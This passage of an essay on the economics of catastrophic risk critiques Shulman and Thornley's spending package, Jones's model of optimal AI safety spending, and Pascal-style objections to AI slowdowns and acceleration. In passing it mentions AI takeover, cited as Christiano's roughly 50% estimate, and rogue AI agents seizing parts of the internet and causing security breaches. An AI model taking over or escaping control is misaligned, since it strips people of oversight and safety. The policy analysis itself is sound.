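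The package's benefit is about 1.6 times its cost. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive. Counting only them, the benefit is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider the inputs behind these figures too cautious. If the package cuts risk by 0.5 percentage points, a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

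Shulman and Thornley take their baseline risks from Toby Ord, who gives 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war over a century. Together these imply that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. But the calculation of benefits doesn't use these baseline risks. It depends on the package cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points, so it won't persuade readers who doubt that figure. Shulman and Thornley support the figure with a thought experiment. They imagine a vast number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

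About $300 billion of the package's roughly $320 billion in itemised costs would go to measures against pandemics, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. The pandemic spending would be worthwhile even if it only prevented outbreaks the size of Covid-19, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters to justify the AI spending in the same way. On the same cautious values, the $10 billion for AI alone would have to cut the decade's risk by about one in 65,000 to pay for itself. That is a modest requirement, but nobody has measured whether $10 billion would meet it.

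Shulman and Thornley had another reason for leaving out future generations. If a government gave full weight to astronomical figures like Bostrom's, it could justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, or pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies. Shulman and Thornley conclude that a democracy can't base policy on this argument, because voters would reject such a government.

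Shulman and Thornley also think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve nearly as much safety as a policy that gives great weight to future generations, because each safety measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving the first chance removes half a percentage point, and halving the second as well removes only another quarter of a point. Someone who thinks the end of humanity would be far worse than the deaths involved may still want to spend more. Shulman and Thornley would let such people persuade their fellow citizens to pay for it. If each American agreed to give $5 a year for the sake of future generations, it would fund $1.65 billion a year of refuges and similar projects.

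### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks the question about AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think that the risk from AI is at least as large. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, so he builds a model in which people divide their income between consumption and safety before a single moment of danger. His baseline assumptions, in a draft from March 2025, are:

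- The danger arrives in ten years and carries a 1% chance of extinction if nobody spends anything on safety.
- Money can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.
- Future generations count for nothing.

In Jones's model, the optimal spending on safety is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It was at least 1% in about 65% of them and zero in a third.

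These shares look too high compared with the results of the simple method. In the baseline, spending a full year of GDP, about $85,000 a person, removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, so the country would pay more than three times its value. The draft seems to count the value of a life in years of consumption but the spending in ten-year periods, which would overstate the value of a life tenfold relative to the cost.

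In Jones's equation, making a life ten times less valuable has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller. Once the units match, optimal spending is therefore 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk, 8.3% for a 5% risk, and zero for the 1% risk in his baseline. The random runs have the same mismatch in units. Jones's argument still supports very heavy spending for someone who accepts the 5% or 10% medians from the surveys of AI researchers, but not for someone who thinks the risk is 1% and that spending reduces it as he assumes.

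Even with a 10% risk, the corrected answer would be zero again if money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half. Jones shows that the effectiveness of spending matters about as much as the size of the risk, but he chose his values for effectiveness without any data on what safety work has achieved. He told a Stanford writer, Gilson (2026), that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

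But his model may be too pessimistic about small budgets, because it assumes that the first billion dollars removes risk at nearly the same rate as the next hundred billion. Shulman and Thornley estimate that less than $100 million a year is spent on the risk of a global catastrophe from AI. When so few people have worked on a problem, the first projects are likely to be the most useful. Someone can consistently support spending a few billion dollars on research while doubting that anyone could usefully spend 8% of GDP.

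### The objection to laws and slowdowns

Since 2023, when prominent researchers began to call for slower AI development, people have used the Pascal objection, or similar objections, against AI laws. By April 2024, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *red teaming existential risk from ai*, had asked whether governments should "halt progress" over risks that nobody can quantify accurately. It argued that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy and that specialists tend to overestimate dangers in their own field. Narayanan and Kapoor made a more careful version of the first point that year.

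Other critics worry about what governments do out of fear. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* credits the investor Peter Thiel with an early warning that excessive regulation of AI, driven by fear, could do more harm than good. The article notes that Thiel has money in AI companies, but the article's concern about emergency powers that outlast the fear doesn't depend on his motives.

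The objection became more common in September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier". Three days before his essay, the technology writer Glyn Moody had filed an article about researchers who wanted a slowdown under the heading "Pascal's-AI-wager". The article, *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), objects to describing AI agents as if they were people, but treats several security breaches by them as worrying. The heading is a joke, and Moody gives no low probability to go with it.

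Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, published two days after Amodei's essay, objects that once extinction is on one side of the calculation, almost any cost on the other side seems acceptable. That is true if the stakes have no limit. But if we count only Americans alive today, a law that cost $100 billion would have to cut the risk of extinction by about one in 33,000 to be worth it, and a critic can ask its supporters why they think it would.

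The article compares AI with the atomic bomb. In 1942 physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others showed by calculation that it could not. The article holds this up as an example for people who make extraordinary claims about AI. But the physicists did their calculations before anyone tested the bomb. AI companies that followed their example would have to show that a system was safe before they built it, which is close to what supporters of a slowdown want.

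In November 2026, Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* attacked the assumptions and mathematics behind p(doom) estimates. Its two authors have spent much of their careers arguing against environmental predictions of catastrophe. They accept that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with AI, but expect the necessary measures to be less sweeping than either side suggests. Their case doesn't depend on comparing AI risk to Pascal's wager.

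The critics' best point is that a slowdown has large and fairly certain costs, while nobody knows how much it would reduce the risk. Some of the costs would be deaths. Shulman and Thornley cite projections that 6.45% of Americans will die of other causes in the next decade, or about 0.65% a year. If advanced AI would halve the death rate, each year of delay would give the average American an extra 0.3% chance of dying. A one-year slowdown would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.3 percentage points just to make up for that. (The requirement is lower if we count years of life, because most of the people who die each year are old.)

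A slowdown might not reduce the risk at all. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, from October 2026, sets out the argument that the United States and China are too afraid of falling behind each other to keep up a pause. Even people who think AI could destroy the world disagree about whether a pause would help. Computers would keep improving during a pause, so AI progress might jump when it ended. If a slowdown is equally likely to cut or raise the risk by one point, it doesn't reduce the risk on average, and the country still bears the cost.

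Supporters can reply that AI development could be slowed without being halted. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi quotes Dean Ball, who signed an open letter about pacing AI development. Ball says most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. That would give up far less than a halt, though it may also reduce the risk less.

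Advocates of reducing AI risk can also make the case without appealing to extinction. The Irish Times column *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (September 2026) argues that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. It counts rogue agents taking over large parts of the internet as reason enough. It accepts that AI bosses may have selfish motives for wanting limits, such as creating a cartel, and notes that governments rightly regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear power.

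Paul Christiano, by contrast, bases his case on a very large risk. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, lectures that 80,000 Hours published in November 2026, Christiano (2026) put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thinks we should probably slow down now. If he is right about the baseline, a slowdown that removed a fiftieth of the risk would cut it by about one percentage point, which would far outweigh a year's delay. But he also thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high under realistic policies, so his view gives some support to critics who doubt how much policy can do.

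### When the decision belongs to a society

A reader replied to Thornley's post about God's coin that arguments over p(doom) are usually about what society should do, not whether one person should change careers. On this reading, people who say that AI safety can't be a Pascal's mugging because p(doom) is high are assuming that governments could greatly reduce the risk if they chose to. Thornley answered that he had mostly heard the argument from people reassuring individuals, and that it fails for individuals. He agreed that for the world or the US government, the assumption was safe enough to leave unstated.

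The objection that one donor's chance of making a difference is too small does not apply to a government, which controls the whole programme. Gowers reports a similar view from Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then left mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman says an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term.

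But Thornley's concession is about what governments could do if they tried hard, and someone can accept it and still oppose a particular law. A reporting requirement in one state, or a pause at one company while its rivals continue, might barely affect the danger. A legislature then has to ask how much the measure changes the risk, as the $1,000 donor does, although it has more ways to find out and can change the law later.

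### Promised benefits

The objection also applies to arguments for developing AI faster. If a tiny chance of extinction multiplied by 10⁵² lives is a bad reason to slow down, then a tiny chance of utopia multiplied by 10⁵² happy lives is a bad reason to speed up. In both cases, the number of lives is so large that it determines the conclusion almost regardless of the probability.

Some advocates of faster AI development don't rely on astronomical stakes. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) bases his case on the billions of people alive today, who he thinks would gain from faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider choice of products. This is an ordinary cost-benefit argument, and it fails if the expected costs exceed the expected benefits.

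Jones (2025), in slides for a talk, calculated how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept if AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year. People with one common set of preferences would accept a 33% risk. More cautious people would accept 2% or less, because extra consumption matters less to them as they get richer. But if AI also halved death rates, even they would accept a risk of about 25%. Jones reasons that it makes no difference to people whether they die of cancer or are killed by AI, so only their total risk of death matters.

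These thresholds assume that the benefits are certain. If there were only a 10% chance that AI would bring them, the 25% threshold would fall to about 3%, and with a one-in-a-million chance it would fall to about one in three million. So if we count only people alive today, a tiny chance of enormous benefits can justify only a tiny risk.

Counting future generations doesn't help the case for speed either. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of millions of years, because starting later takes away very little of a vast future. To use such a future as a reason to hurry, you have to argue that waiting might prevent it.

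In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (30 November 2026), wolajacy argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. According to wolajacy, rapid progress depends on a surge of investment, and a pause would frighten investors and probably cause an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress. This may be right about the markets. But wolajacy also says that Moore's law, the long-run growth in the power of computer chips, would continue to push AI forward, which suggests that a pause would delay superintelligence rather than prevent it.
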